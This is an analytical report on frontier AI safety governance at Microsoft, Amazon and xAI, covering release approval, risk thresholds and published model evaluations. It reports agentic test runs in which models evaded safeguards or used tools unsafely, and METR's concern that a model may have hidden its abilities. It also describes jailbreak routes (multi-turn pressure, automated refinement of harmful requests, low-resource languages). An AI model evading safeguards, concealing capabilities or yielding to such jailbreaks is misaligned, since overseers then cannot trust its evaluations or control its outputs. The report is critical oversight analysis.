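Microsoft's framework has no thresholds for loss of control or harmful manipulation. The company is still researching how to test for both before release and how much risk to accept. Yet the framework requires staff to score every tracked capability against its thresholds, so they either leave two of the five scores blank or make up the criteria themselves.

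After engineers have added safeguards, staff test the model again. If the risk is still above medium, they must reduce it further, and if they can't, Microsoft will pause development and deployment. Otherwise the Executive Officers or their delegates receive the test documents and a recommendation stating that the risk is now low or medium, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy it safely with the planned safeguards and documentation. Benefits can't justify releasing a high-risk model, because the first claim must also hold. The framework doesn't name the people who write the recommendation, but they have considerable influence because a busy executive will usually start from their account of the evidence.

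The officers must also judge whether the staff tried in good faith to find out what the model can do, which is hard for anyone who hasn't read the test records.

Internal audit and the board oversee the framework as they do other corporate matters, and employees can report concerns anonymously. The framework doesn't specify how often auditors look at frontier assessments, or whether they can see a model's records before its release. The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to Microsoft's practices under the framework before the company adopts them, but has no stated role in approving models, though an executive could choose that officer as a delegate.

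### The people behind the titles

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the latest annual report on the whole programme, names Natasha Crampton as Chief Responsible AI Officer. Brad Smith, the company's president and vice chair, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead a Responsible AI Council of corporate vice presidents from across the business. The programme's leaders report regularly to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee.

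Smith and Scott are the most likely "Executive Officers", although the framework doesn't name them. The council meets quarterly for oversight, which is too seldom to decide on individual releases, so either the executives approve models between meetings or, more probably, delegates do much of the approving. Delegation is normal in a company of this size, but the framework doesn't limit who can be a delegate. At Meta, the head of the lab approves the lab's own models. Microsoft's arrangement separates approval from development more than Meta's does, but an executive could remove that separation by delegating to someone in Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's models.

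Below the executives, product teams do much of the work, supported by division-level leaders and a network of responsible-AI "champions". A newly rewritten Responsible AI Standard sets core requirements for all these teams and extra ones for cases such as frontier models. Microsoft gives a similar description in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which publishes companies' answers to a common set of questions, and describes the frontier framework as an additional layer for highly capable models.

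The two most important central groups are the Office of Responsible AI and the AI Red Team. The Office handles "Sensitive Uses", such as systems that affect access to healthcare, could injure someone or could restrict human rights. Since 2025 it has also run an Emerging Technologies programme for what Microsoft calls frontier capabilities, but the examples are memory and agents that operate a computer, which are very different concerns from biological weapons. The AI Red Team attacks new and high-impact systems, by hand and with automated tools, to find out how they fail.

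Microsoft reports that the programme handled nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews, about 48 a week, and more than 450 Sensitive Use cases from July 2025 to June 2026. Its AI Red Team carried out over 100 operations in 2025, 50% more than in 2024. These figures show a functioning organisation with a heavy caseload, but not how many people do the work. Few of the cases can have been frontier assessments, because Microsoft builds few frontier-scale models. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped to rewrite the Standard, though most of them presumably never test a model for catastrophic risk.

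Microsoft relies partly on outsiders for specialist knowledge. It worked with ten firms on general AI risks and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that have deep expertise in severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also has agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute to let their experts examine its models. It is unclear how much of this expertise Microsoft has in-house. If it employs only a few biologists, when to call in outside testers becomes one of the most important decisions in the process.

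The transparency report also casts doubt on how much the 2026 revision changed. Microsoft lists the new framework among its steps to prepare for loss of control, but also says that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". Perhaps staff were already studying loss of control and manipulation, and the revision only made this public. That would be consistent with the missing thresholds, since Microsoft added the two risks without giving anyone a new rule to apply.

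### MAI-Thinking-1 and the missing rating

Microsoft promises in the framework to publish a model's risk classification. MAI-Thinking-1 is an obvious model to check, since Microsoft AI describes it as competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of benchmarks. Neither the technical report's chapters on evaluation and red teaming nor Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* gives a level on the framework's scale. The card refers readers to the technical report for safety. Under headings such as acceptable use policy and public data summary, it states that "the provider has not supplied this information", although the provider is Microsoft itself.

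The technical report describes structured tests of dangerous capabilities, including uplift studies, as "out of scope for this release". Without such tests staff could hardly have given a rating, but it doesn't follow that they broke the rules, because the model may have been too small for the framework to apply. Microsoft AI trained it on 33.55 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, with about 35 billion of its parameters active at a time. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token:

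6 × (3.47 × 10¹⁰) × (3.355 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and less than a tenth of the US threshold. The figure excludes reinforcement learning, and another 3 × 10²⁴ operations would have put the model over the EU threshold. Even if it did exceed that threshold, its results on general benchmarks may still have made further assessment unnecessary, since Microsoft AI acknowledges that the model "does not lead the field". Either explanation would be reasonable, and Microsoft AI could have stated which was correct in one sentence of the model card.

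According to the report, Microsoft AI's own red teamers, a mix of safety researchers and outside annotators it recruited for the job, attacked successive versions of the model in fifteen rounds. They used more than 2,170 scenarios in 25 policy categories, and each scenario ran for five to ten turns of conversation so that they could get past a first refusal. The overall success rate of attacks in the priority categories fell by roughly 22 percent between the unprotected version and the final candidate.

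The company's central AI Red Team and outside vendors then tested the model independently. They found that it was vulnerable to an automated method that keeps refining a harmful request until one version works. They also got it to produce content in Yoruba, Telugu, Burmese and other languages that it reliably refused to produce in English. Microsoft AI used both findings to create new training data. This is the clearest public evidence that the division of labour between builders and a separate team in Microsoft's programme works in practice.

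But these tests mostly measured whether people could get the model to break its rules, which is not enough for a pre-mitigation rating. Microsoft AI found that MAI-Thinking-1 balanced refusing dangerous requests about weapons and answering harmless ones better than Sonnet 4.6 did. A model with no useful knowledge of weapons could refuse the dangerous requests equally well.

Microsoft's transparency report lists agentic risks, which arise when a model uses tools and acts on its own, among the main concerns for MAI-Thinking-1, but Microsoft AI's own red teamers did not include tool use in their programme. Others may have tested it later, because the company first offered the model to selected customers and then, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), opened a public preview in August.

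The safety staff at Microsoft AI may soon have a second set of rules to apply. In September 2026 the division opened a consultation on a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft bars the company's models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The code is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026), so the question of who enforces it is left to the final version.

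Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) announced seven models in November. One of them, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, appears to be intended for security work, according to gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026). Microsoft's procedure could miss a dangerous model of this kind. A small model with specialised training could be good at finding software flaws and still fall below the legal computing thresholds, in which case nobody would have to run even the general benchmarks. If somebody ran them anyway, the model might get unremarkable scores in mathematics and long-text reasoning. In either case, the experts who could recognise the danger would see the model only if someone decided to look beyond what the framework requires.

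## Amazon: an evaluation team that reports to senior executives

Ten people from a group called Amazon Nova Responsible AI are named on at least one of two papers about Amazon's framework assessments, published in July 2025 and January 2026. Amazon's framework requires the evaluation team to alert three senior offices when a model crosses a risk threshold. But Amazon wound down most of its Nova models in 2026 and gave its frontier work to a different group, so it is unclear who assesses its strongest models now.

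### One threshold for each risk

Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* for the Paris summit in February 2025. It applies to "frontier models developed by Amazon" but does not define the term or set a computing threshold. Staff must re-test a released model before any major update that could meaningfully improve its abilities. The framework does not assign anyone to decide which models are frontier models or which updates are major.

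It covers three risks, each with a single Critical Capability Threshold:

- **Weapons:** the model gives expert-level, interactive instruction that would let a non-specialist reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Cyberattacks:** the model lets a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
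- **Automated AI research:** the model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

For weapons and cyberattacks, only help beyond publicly available research and tools counts, which is a moving baseline.

These are high thresholds. A model that could teach a novice to produce a pathogen but not to spread it would fall short of the first. Microsoft has four risk levels and Meta has three, but Amazon's staff only decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a model just below it gets the same rating as a harmless one. The burden of proof differs too. Meta rated Muse Spark high because its staff could not rule out that the model would help attackers, whereas Amazon requires extra safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold.

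Staff first run a "maximal capability evaluation" to find the limits of what the model can do. They use benchmarks, attacks by in-house and outside experts, and uplift studies. Amazon acknowledges that one evaluation usually won't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, so somebody has to weigh the results together. If the model is over a threshold, the development team adds safeguards and staff test whether they work. Amazon won't deploy the model until the safeguards work, but METR noted that the framework has no conditions for halting development.

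### What reaches the executives

The evaluation team must report any evaluation that exceeds a threshold to Amazon's senior leadership. The report goes to the senior vice-president for the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then reviews the safeguard plan, approves the safeguards before deployment, and considers the results of the safeguard tests as part of a "go/no-go decision".

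Sending the report to three offices makes it harder to suppress. At Meta, the head of the lab can approve a model over the risk director's objection, and no other executive has a defined role. Amazon's Chief Security Officer and lawyers don't run the model business, so they have less reason to want a launch. But the framework doesn't specify whether the three recipients decide together or what happens if they disagree, so the senior vice-president could both receive the warning and make the final decision.

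If the evaluators conclude that a model is below the threshold, Amazon requires only that somebody review the results "during launch processes". That conclusion may therefore be the most important decision in the procedure, and no named executive has to check it. Suppose two biologists disagree about whether a novice could "reliably" build a weapon with a model's help. The team knows in advance that if it decides a novice could, three senior offices will get a report and the launch will probably be delayed, whereas otherwise the launch will go ahead as planned.

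Executives might stop reading long safety reports if they received one for every model, while a rare report would get their attention. This argument for reporting only exceptions is weaker at a company that releases only a few frontier models a year. Amazon could also require a short report on any near miss, which would take executives little time to read.

The framework is part of a company-wide Responsible AI Governance Program, which is supposed to make compliance visible across Amazon. The governance section gives no role to internal audit or the board. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which answers questions from the OECD, describes a central Responsible AI Governance team that coordinates policy and compliance. Other responsible-AI teams set requirements for product builders and assess their progress. This arrangement resembles a second line of defence.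 On testing for catastrophic risks, though, Amazon mostly refers readers to the framework and the Nova Premier evaluation, and it doesn't identify a team or officer responsible for the tests.

Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least annually, so the first review was due by February 2026. The evaluation team still cited the 2025 version in January, after California's law had taken effect. It is unclear whether Amazon has since revised the text for the new American and European rules. The 2025 version doesn't cover loss of control or harmful manipulation as separate risks, both of which Microsoft added in 2026. It also doesn't assign anyone the assurance role in the EU's Code of Practice, which Amazon has signed. Amazon may have explained its arrangements in more detail to the AI Office.

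### Testing Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Nova Premier, then Amazon's most capable model, was safe for public release. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion about a newer reasoning model. In both papers, the team combined automated benchmarks with work by human experts in each of the three risk areas.

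On weapons, the benchmarks measured hazardous knowledge and the ability to correct or plan laboratory procedures. The January paper gives scores for both models and an older one, Nova 1.0 Pro:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Nova 1.0 Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous biological knowledge | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP-Chem | Hazardous chemical knowledge | 63% | 66% | 71% |
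| ProtocolQA | Finding the fix for a faulty lab procedure | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-Bench | Open-ended work on biological protocols | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting complex virology | 15% | 30% | 29% |

The most striking result is in the last row, where both newer models beat expert virologists, who average only 22.1 percent on that test even with internet access. This doesn't put either model over Amazon's threshold, because answering hard questions is much less than guiding a novice through an attack. The July paper has no result for this test, so readers learned Premier's score only six months later, in a paper about another model.

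Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, did the expert work on weapons. It selected 120 prompts for Premier, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems, and had three specialists score each answer. The model refused 17 percent of the prompts and partly deflected another 18 percent. It answered the other 78 prompts directly, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely not answer. These direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold.

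A company with an intermediate risk level might have assigned it to Premier. Amazon's framework has no such level, so the finding meant only that Premier was below the threshold, and nobody had to send the three offices a special report.

For Nova 2.0 Lite, Nemesys ran a much larger uplift study with nearly 800 participants. It placed the model below the overall weapons threshold but found a meaningful improvement in the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon then strengthened its filters and increased its monitoring of the relevant topics. The team deserves credit for this, because the framework didn't require extra safeguards below the threshold. The framework again didn't require a special report. Krishna and colleagues describe the study in one paragraph, without giving the size of the effect or results from a retest with the stronger filters. The Premier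 study couldn't have revealed a similar problem with radiological weapons, because all 120 of its prompts were about biology.

### Inability or restraint

The cyber results are harder to interpret. Premier showed more security knowledge than its predecessor but did no better on 40 hacking challenges. Amazon's security teams also tried to get it to find flaws in old versions of open-source software and to write malware that would escape detection. They concluded that it had capable guardrails. In one challenge, content filters stopped Premier before it could produce a working attack. In others, it described the right approach but didn't carry it out, which Krishna and colleagues thought probably reflected "alignment-driven behavior rather than a gap in technical knowledge".

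If that explanation is right, the tests measured Premier with its safeguards on, so they did not establish the limits of its abilities, which is the purpose of a maximal capability evaluation. An attacker who bypassed the safeguards might get much further than the testers did. In the invented example, Harrier's maker avoided this mistake by repeating its biology test on a version without refusal training.

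Nova 2.0 Lite did somewhat better than Nova 1.0 Pro on the hacking challenges, mainly the easy ones. Red teamers then connected the new model to Hack The Box, a training service with realistic networks to break into. They let it work alone, gave it more context where it failed, and finally had people work alongside it. It helped only marginally, in cloud security, where the improvement was within 10 percent of a human baseline.

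The January paper is inconsistent about the cyber threshold. In one passage Krishna and colleagues define it as enabling a "non-expert" to find and exploit valuable vulnerabilities, while the framework refers to a moderately skilled person. A non-expert needs more help, so a model could cross the framework's threshold and still fall below the one in that passage. Because the framework has only one threshold per risk, the wording can determine whether a model is judged to have crossed it. The team's conclusion does refer to moderately skilled people, so this may be only a drafting error.

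The team tested automated research with RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering tasks. Both models wrote sensible plans and competent code but often failed to finish the tasks. When asked to repair a damaged language model, Nova 2.0 Lite copied in parts from a smaller model without checking that they would fit. METR reviewed the results and judged both models to be below the threshold.

METR also noticed that safeguard filters had been active in some of Premier's trials, and it recommended repeating certain tests with them off in case the model was hiding its abilities. For Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon gave METR information that helped it rule out a severe underestimate of the model's abilities. This suggests Amazon's staff took the criticism seriously, at least for automated research.

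For the July paper, the team put groups of AI agents through 100 simulated research projects and had other models judge their behaviour. These judges flagged conduct such as unsafe use of tools or evading safeguards in 56 percent of scenarios with Premier and 33 percent with its predecessor. Staff reviewed the cases and found that none crossed a threshold. The January paper's introduction still lists multi-agent stress tests among the methods, but the paper gives no results from them for Nova 2.0 Lite.

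Amazon also claims more support from outsiders than it shows. In January the team wrote that external reviewers "concur that the model is safe for public release". But in the statement the paper reproduces, METR concluded only that Nova 2.0 Lite does not cross the threshold for automated AI research, and it relied mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied. Nemesys assessed weapons. Neither paper names an outside tester for cyberattacks, so the claim that outsiders found the models safe overall is based on reviews of only two of the three risks.

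### The ten authors

Five people co-wrote both papers: Satyapriya Krishna, Matteo Memelli, Abhinav Mohanty, Payal Motwani and Rahul Gupta. Ninareh Mehrabi and Vincent Ponzo co-wrote only the first, while Tong Wang, Claire O'Brien Rajkumar and Spyros Matsoukas co-wrote only the second. Matsoukas gave feedback on the first paper, according to its acknowledgements.

Apart from job advertisements, these lists are among the best public evidence of who does Amazon's testing. They show a core of people who assessed at least two models, so Amazon didn't assemble a new team for each launch. They don't show how many people Amazon employs for this work, because the security staff who tried to make malware with Premier may not be listed, and some people who are listed may have spent most of their time on other things.

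The group's name suggests it belonged to the Nova organisation, or at least worked closely with it. If so, the evaluators probably reported on models to the executive in charge of their own part of the company. Amazon hasn't published an organisation chart that would confirm this.

### From Nova to Frontier Model Research

In December 2025 Amazon put foundation models, custom chips and quantum computing under Peter DeSantis, a senior vice-president. Pieter Abbeel, who had joined from the robotics start-up Covariant, took charge of the Frontier Model Research group. The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* reports that Rohit Prasad, the previous head of AI, left at the end of 2025, and that David Luan, who had founded Amazon's AGI Lab, left in February. Amazon also closed the lab's San Francisco site, which had 80 people. Amazon's framework had listed the lab among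 the company's investments in advanced safety research.

By July 2026 Amazon had deprioritised most of its Nova models. It had scheduled Premier's retirement for 14 September and planned to keep developing Nova 2 Lite and a few other products, according to eWEEK's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026). The company had also cut jobs in its AGI organisation, including roles in model customisation, post-training and data services. eWEEK doesn't mention evaluation staff, but developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests during post-training, so these cuts could have weakened the safeguards even if every evaluator stayed.

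The evaluators may have moved to Abbeel's group, stayed with the remaining Nova products or left the company. Amazon still needs some of their work on Nova, because the framework calls for new tests before a major update to Nova 2 Lite. In the January paper, Amazon also promised safety reports on later Nova models as they became generally available. That promise doesn't clearly cover a model with another name from another group, although the framework covers all of Amazon's frontier models.

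The reorganisation also affected who receives a warning. DeSantis is senior vice-president for foundational AI models, custom silicon and quantum computing (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*), and is presumably now the "SVP for the model development team". DeSantis is also responsible for the chips on which Amazon runs its models for customers, so a delayed launch could hurt both businesses. This makes the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel more important as recipients.

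### Ergo

Frontier Model Research released its first major model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026, with weights that anyone can download. Ergo is built for software engineering and long autonomous tasks. Amazon (2026) reports in *Introducing Amazon Ergo* that the model solved 65.4 percent of the company's internal coding test, ahead of every other open model in the comparison and of the older closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The current Opus 5.5 scored 85.3 percent.

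It is unclear whether Amazon published a framework assessment with Ergo. The framework requires the company to publish information about its safety evaluation "in connection with" a launch, but allows this to appear in ordinary model documentation. The assessment could therefore be in the model card Amazon has provided on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. *Amazon launches Ergo, a cost-effective open-weights AI model built for “real-world work”* (Paul, 2026), a short account of the launch, mentions an acceptable-use policy and Amazon's ambition to build "safe frontier intelligence" but no assessment, though a news summary could easily omit one. A full paper may also come later. Nova 2 Lite came out on 2 December 2025 (AIAL, *Nova 2 Lite*, 2026), and its evaluation paper followed in January.

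Amazon calls Ergo a frontier model, so its own framework should apply whatever the law requires. Its legal obligations depend on how much computing Amazon used to train the model. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which about 55 billion are active at a time. By the same rule of thumb as for MAI-Thinking-1, the original training run would have reached the EU's computing threshold at about 30 trillion tokens and California's at about 300 trillion. Microsoft used slightly more than 30 trillion tokens for MAI-Thinking-1. Ergo could easily be over the EU's threshold but is probably below California's, unless Amazon used an enormous amount of computing for reinforcement learning.

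An assessment matters more for Ergo than it did for the Nova models, because Amazon can't rely on the same safeguards. When Nemesys found that Nova 2.0 Lite could help someone plan a radiological attack, Amazon responded with filters and monitoring, but neither protects a model running on somebody else's hardware. The licence also lets users fine-tune Ergo. The acceptable-use policy still applies, but a person planning an attack is unlikely to obey it. Amazon's framework lists training that makes models resistant to malicious fine-tuning, but somebody would have to test whether it works on Ergo.

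Amazon's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks allow the evaluators to compare Ergo with what attackers already have, so they could argue that it adds little. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, another downloadable model, beats Ergo on several public benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it scored 63.3 percent to Ergo's 46.2. But these benchmarks mostly test coding and office work, and a model that is worse at coding may have more knowledge of pathogens, so the team would still have to test both models for dangerous abilities. If the team found a serious problem after the launch, Amazon could withdraw Ergo from its own cloud service but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

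## xAI: risk owners whom its framework does not name

In February 2025 xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, said it intended to appoint risk owners for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It has published three more versions of its framework since then, and none names a risk owner or confirms that xAI has appointed one. Under the current version, dated 30 June 2026, xAI can release a model only if the risk is acceptable, but the framework doesn't identify who decides this.

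xAI now belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. It took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, a month after SpaceX listed its shares, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The framework is in the name of XAI LLC, the legal entity, and doesn't mention SpaceX, so it is unclear whether anyone at the parent company has a say in releases.

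### Four versions in sixteen months

xAI wrote the draft for future models only and left its numbers open. For the Virology Capabilities Test, which Amazon also uses, the threshold was "X%", with 15 percent as a suggestion. The rule for using the numbers was clearer: safeguards would count as adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within the thresholds. xAI also promised that external red teams would attack the safeguards, and that employees could report breaches of the framework anonymously.

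The final version came in August 2025, about three months later than planned, and set two firm limits (xAI, 2025). Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on a benchmark that xAI had developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The second limit was very loose, since Grok passed if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure.

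In the August text, xAI no longer listed the three areas of responsibility and wrote only that "we integrate the approach of designating risk owners". A company could truthfully say this before it had appointed any.

xAI (2025) revised the framework on 30 December 2025, two days before California's SB 53 took effect. It kept both limits and gave the risk owners more to do. Besides reducing risks, they would now watch for incidents and carry out "periodic audits" to enforce the framework. This made them responsible for auditing work that was partly their own, which the three lines of defence are supposed to prevent.

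In June 2026, xAI (2026) rewrote the framework using the vocabulary of the EU's Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security Chapter it has signed. The new version has four main risk areas instead of two: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. xAI also removed both numerical limits and the risk owners' audits from the framework.

| | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
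|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk owners | Planned, for example one each for weapons, cyber and loss of control | An "approach" of designating people to reduce risks | They also audit compliance and watch for incidents | They reduce risks and watch for incidents; mentioned only under incident reporting |
| Numerical thresholds | Suggestions only | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions answered; fewer than 1 in 2 lies on MASK | Unchanged | None |
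| Outside review | External red teams would attack the safeguards | Named partners helped to identify dangerous steps; outsiders tested hacking ability | Unchanged | Expert red teaming is an option; no partner named |
| Employee reporting | Anonymous, with protection from retaliation | Unchanged | Unchanged | "Employee escalation", with no promise of anonymity or protection |

The partners named in the two middle versions were SecureBio, the research organisation RAND, the US standards institute NIST, and EBRC, a consortium for engineering biology. They helped xAI work out which steps towards a biological or chemical weapon its filters should block. xAI may still work with them, but it no longer mentions them in the framework. SB 53 also still protects employees who assess critical safety risks, whatever the framework leaves out.

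The June version is stricter in one respect, because it drops an exception found in all three earlier versions. They allowed for a release whose benefits outweighed the risk that a benchmark had revealed, such as a model that was good at hacking but would help defenders more than attackers. The June version also makes acceptable risk a condition for continuing to develop a model. METR had found no condition for halting development in xAI's framework in December 2025, so this fills a gap, though in very general terms.

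The June text appears to be the latest version. The company still cited it in August, in its safety report on Grok 4.6.

### Who decides under the June version

The framework covers xAI's "frontier AI models, such as Grok", but doesn't define the term or set a computing threshold. xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and says it "may" run smaller evaluations at other times, for example when it releases an updated model. It also makes evaluation a precondition for public release, so every new model needs some evaluation, and somebody has to decide whether a smaller one is enough. Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August 2026, about a month after Grok 4.5. Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September with a new base model, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. If xAI keeps up this pace and carries out only one full assessment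 a year, most of its models will get a smaller evaluation.

xAI lists many ways to test a model, including question sets, red teaming, simulations and uplift studies with human participants. The list begins with "may include", so the testers can choose among them. The framework doesn't specify which team does the testing or what qualifications its members need.

The framework also doesn't say who rates the risk. xAI estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, then reviews "risk tiers" that it doesn't define. That is little detail for a document that California requires to describe the company's thresholds. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment" of the evidence, including how reliable the tests were.

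Suppose a new version of Grok answers 4 percent of restricted biology questions. Under the December framework, this would have been within the 5 percent limit, and any employee with the test results could have confirmed it. Under the June framework, somebody has to decide whether 4 percent is acceptable and leaves a sufficient safety margin. If a biologist thinks the margin is too small and the head of the Grok team disagrees, the framework doesn't specify whose opinion counts.

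xAI's framework also does not name who signs off on a release. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon assign that decision to officers or senior executives, but xAI's framework assigns it to the company itself: "xAI will only proceed" if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, xAI can limit some features to trusted users, add controls for particular groups, or repeat the assessment. The framework does not name who chooses among these options either.

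The governance section of xAI's framework mentions "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" to make sure that risk management follows the framework, but it doesn't name the people who conduct them. If lawyers and compliance staff carry them out, the reviews will be more independent than audits by the risk owners themselves. But xAI doesn't say whether the reviewers can see test records or delay a launch, and it gives no role to an internal audit department or the board.

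The framework requires even less for publication. xAI promises to document the results of its assessments, but the framework no longer lists what the company might publish, as earlier versions did. An employee or lawyer must still decide what goes into the reports that SB 53 requires.

So none of the six steps has an identifiable decision-maker. Risk owners are the only individuals with a defined task, and the framework describes that task in a section about incidents. They may do much more in practice. If three senior people own the main risks and write the ratings, xAI could say so without revealing anything useful to an attacker or competitor.

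xAI's governance section promises practices that "ensure the implementation of the processes in this FAIF" (the abbreviation for the framework), which closely follows the wording of SB 53. This looks like the work of a lawyer who wanted to meet the legal requirement and promise nothing more, which would explain why the framework doesn't name its risk owners. xAI may have named them in the unredacted version for the EU's AI Office.

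### What the Grok safety reports reveal

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on 20 August, the same day as the August framework. Like later reports, it has only the company as its author.

In its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI wrote "we believe" that the model presented a low risk of malicious use and loss of control, without explaining who "we" were. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes testing before release as largely similar to that for Grok 4. For the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), outside evaluators tested how well the model refused harmful requests, but they used an early snapshot, and further training can change how a model responds. In its card for Grok 4.5, xAI says its results come from the final version unless it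 states otherwise.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is far more detailed. The company tested the model's hacking and biological abilities without the safeguards that protect the public version. Amazon's testers did not always do this with Nova Premier. Grok 4.6 reproduced or exploited 79.7 percent of the known software flaws in the CyberGym benchmark, compared with 83.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

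xAI also gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok, and it says they corroborated its own results on hacking. It doesn't name these evaluators, who may have asked for anonymity. Elsewhere in the card it thanks fourteen evaluation partners by name, but most of them measured skills such as coding, legal work and the design of mechanical parts. Scale AI is the only partner credited with a safety result, on refusing radiological and nuclear requests.

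The card's main conclusion about weapons is impossible to check. SpaceXAI writes that Grok 4.6 is below the framework's "safety thresholds" on dual-use knowledge (knowledge that could serve both research and an attack), but the June framework it cites contains no such thresholds. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three times the expert average. If one of the unpublished thresholds applies to this test, it must be above 67.4 percent, although xAI suggested 15 percent in the draft. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the draft figure may have been meant for a model with its safeguards on and scoring methods may differ. But somebody has either set a threshold for this test or decided that this one result doesn't matter much, and neither the number nor the reasoning is public.

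A second difficulty is that Grok's results depend heavily on who designed the test. Three sets of biological requests produced very different rates of refusal:

| Test | Designed by | Type of request | Grok 4.6 refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autointent-Bio | The company | Dangerous questions, mixed with harmless ones | 100% |
| BioUseBench | The company | Questions without malicious intent that could still help an attacker; production safeguards off | 90.7% |
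| BioSecBench-Refusal | LatchBio | Tasks that look like ordinary research and hide the danger in data or mislabelled files | 59.2% |

The old limit of 1 in 20 means refusing more than 95 percent of restricted requests. Grok 4.6 would pass on the first test and fail on the other two, which shows how much the person who picks the test can affect the result. The limit applied to a different benchmark, so these results don't show that the company dropped it because Grok couldn't meet it.

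The last figure comes from xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), a post about an independent analysis by LatchBio, which makes tools for biologists. Grok 4.6 was the best model in the comparison and the only one to score above 50 percent on both refusing dangerous tasks and completing routine ones. It still failed to refuse about two in five dangerous tasks. LatchBio tested the model after its initial release, so the results can't have informed the launch decision, though they could inform later changes.

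In the same post, the company says it considers excessive refusals and the risk of aiding malicious use "equally serious". That is a strong assumption to build into a judgement of residual risk, because an engineered pathogen could do far more damage than a delayed experiment. It has some basis, since a model that refuses routine work could slow down the researchers who detect outbreaks. The post doesn't name the person or team that adopted this assumption and so influenced every release decision about biology.

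The August card for Grok 4.6 also has no section on harmful manipulation, although this is one of the framework's four main risks and the company assessed it for Grok 4.20 in April. For loss of control, the card includes only two measures, dishonesty and sycophancy. It includes no uplift study with human participants, although Amazon ran one for Nova 2.0 Lite, a weaker model. It contains no statement that the overall risk is acceptable, which is the framework's condition for release.

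Five days after publishing the card, SpaceXAI corrected the results of four tests. Three concerned safety: HackerBench (which measures responses to hacking requests), a self-harm test, and MASK. The changelog doesn't give the original numbers or identify who found the errors. Correcting the errors openly was better than leaving them in place, but if the executives approved the release based on the original figures, somebody should have asked whether the corrections changed the decision.

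Deutscher reports that xAI claims record scores for Grok 4.7 on LatchBio's benchmark and on HackerBench. LatchBio's benchmark is independent, but HackerBench is xAI's own, so that claim depends on the unnamed staff who built the test and scored the competing models.

### Records, allegations and replies

Neither the four versions of the framework nor the Grok 4.6 card names anyone who leads safety work at xAI. The clearest record of the company's structure comes from February 2026, when Musk reorganised it after two co-founders left. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) lists four core areas: the Grok chatbot and voice product, coding, the Imagine video product, and Macrohard, a software company that AI agents are supposed to run. Musk told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration."

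None of the four areas is safety. xAI could still have had safety staff, for example in a group inside the Grok team, close to the models it tests. Such a group would probably report to the people responsible for launching Grok. Musk could presumably overrule anyone on a release, though the framework gives him no formal role.

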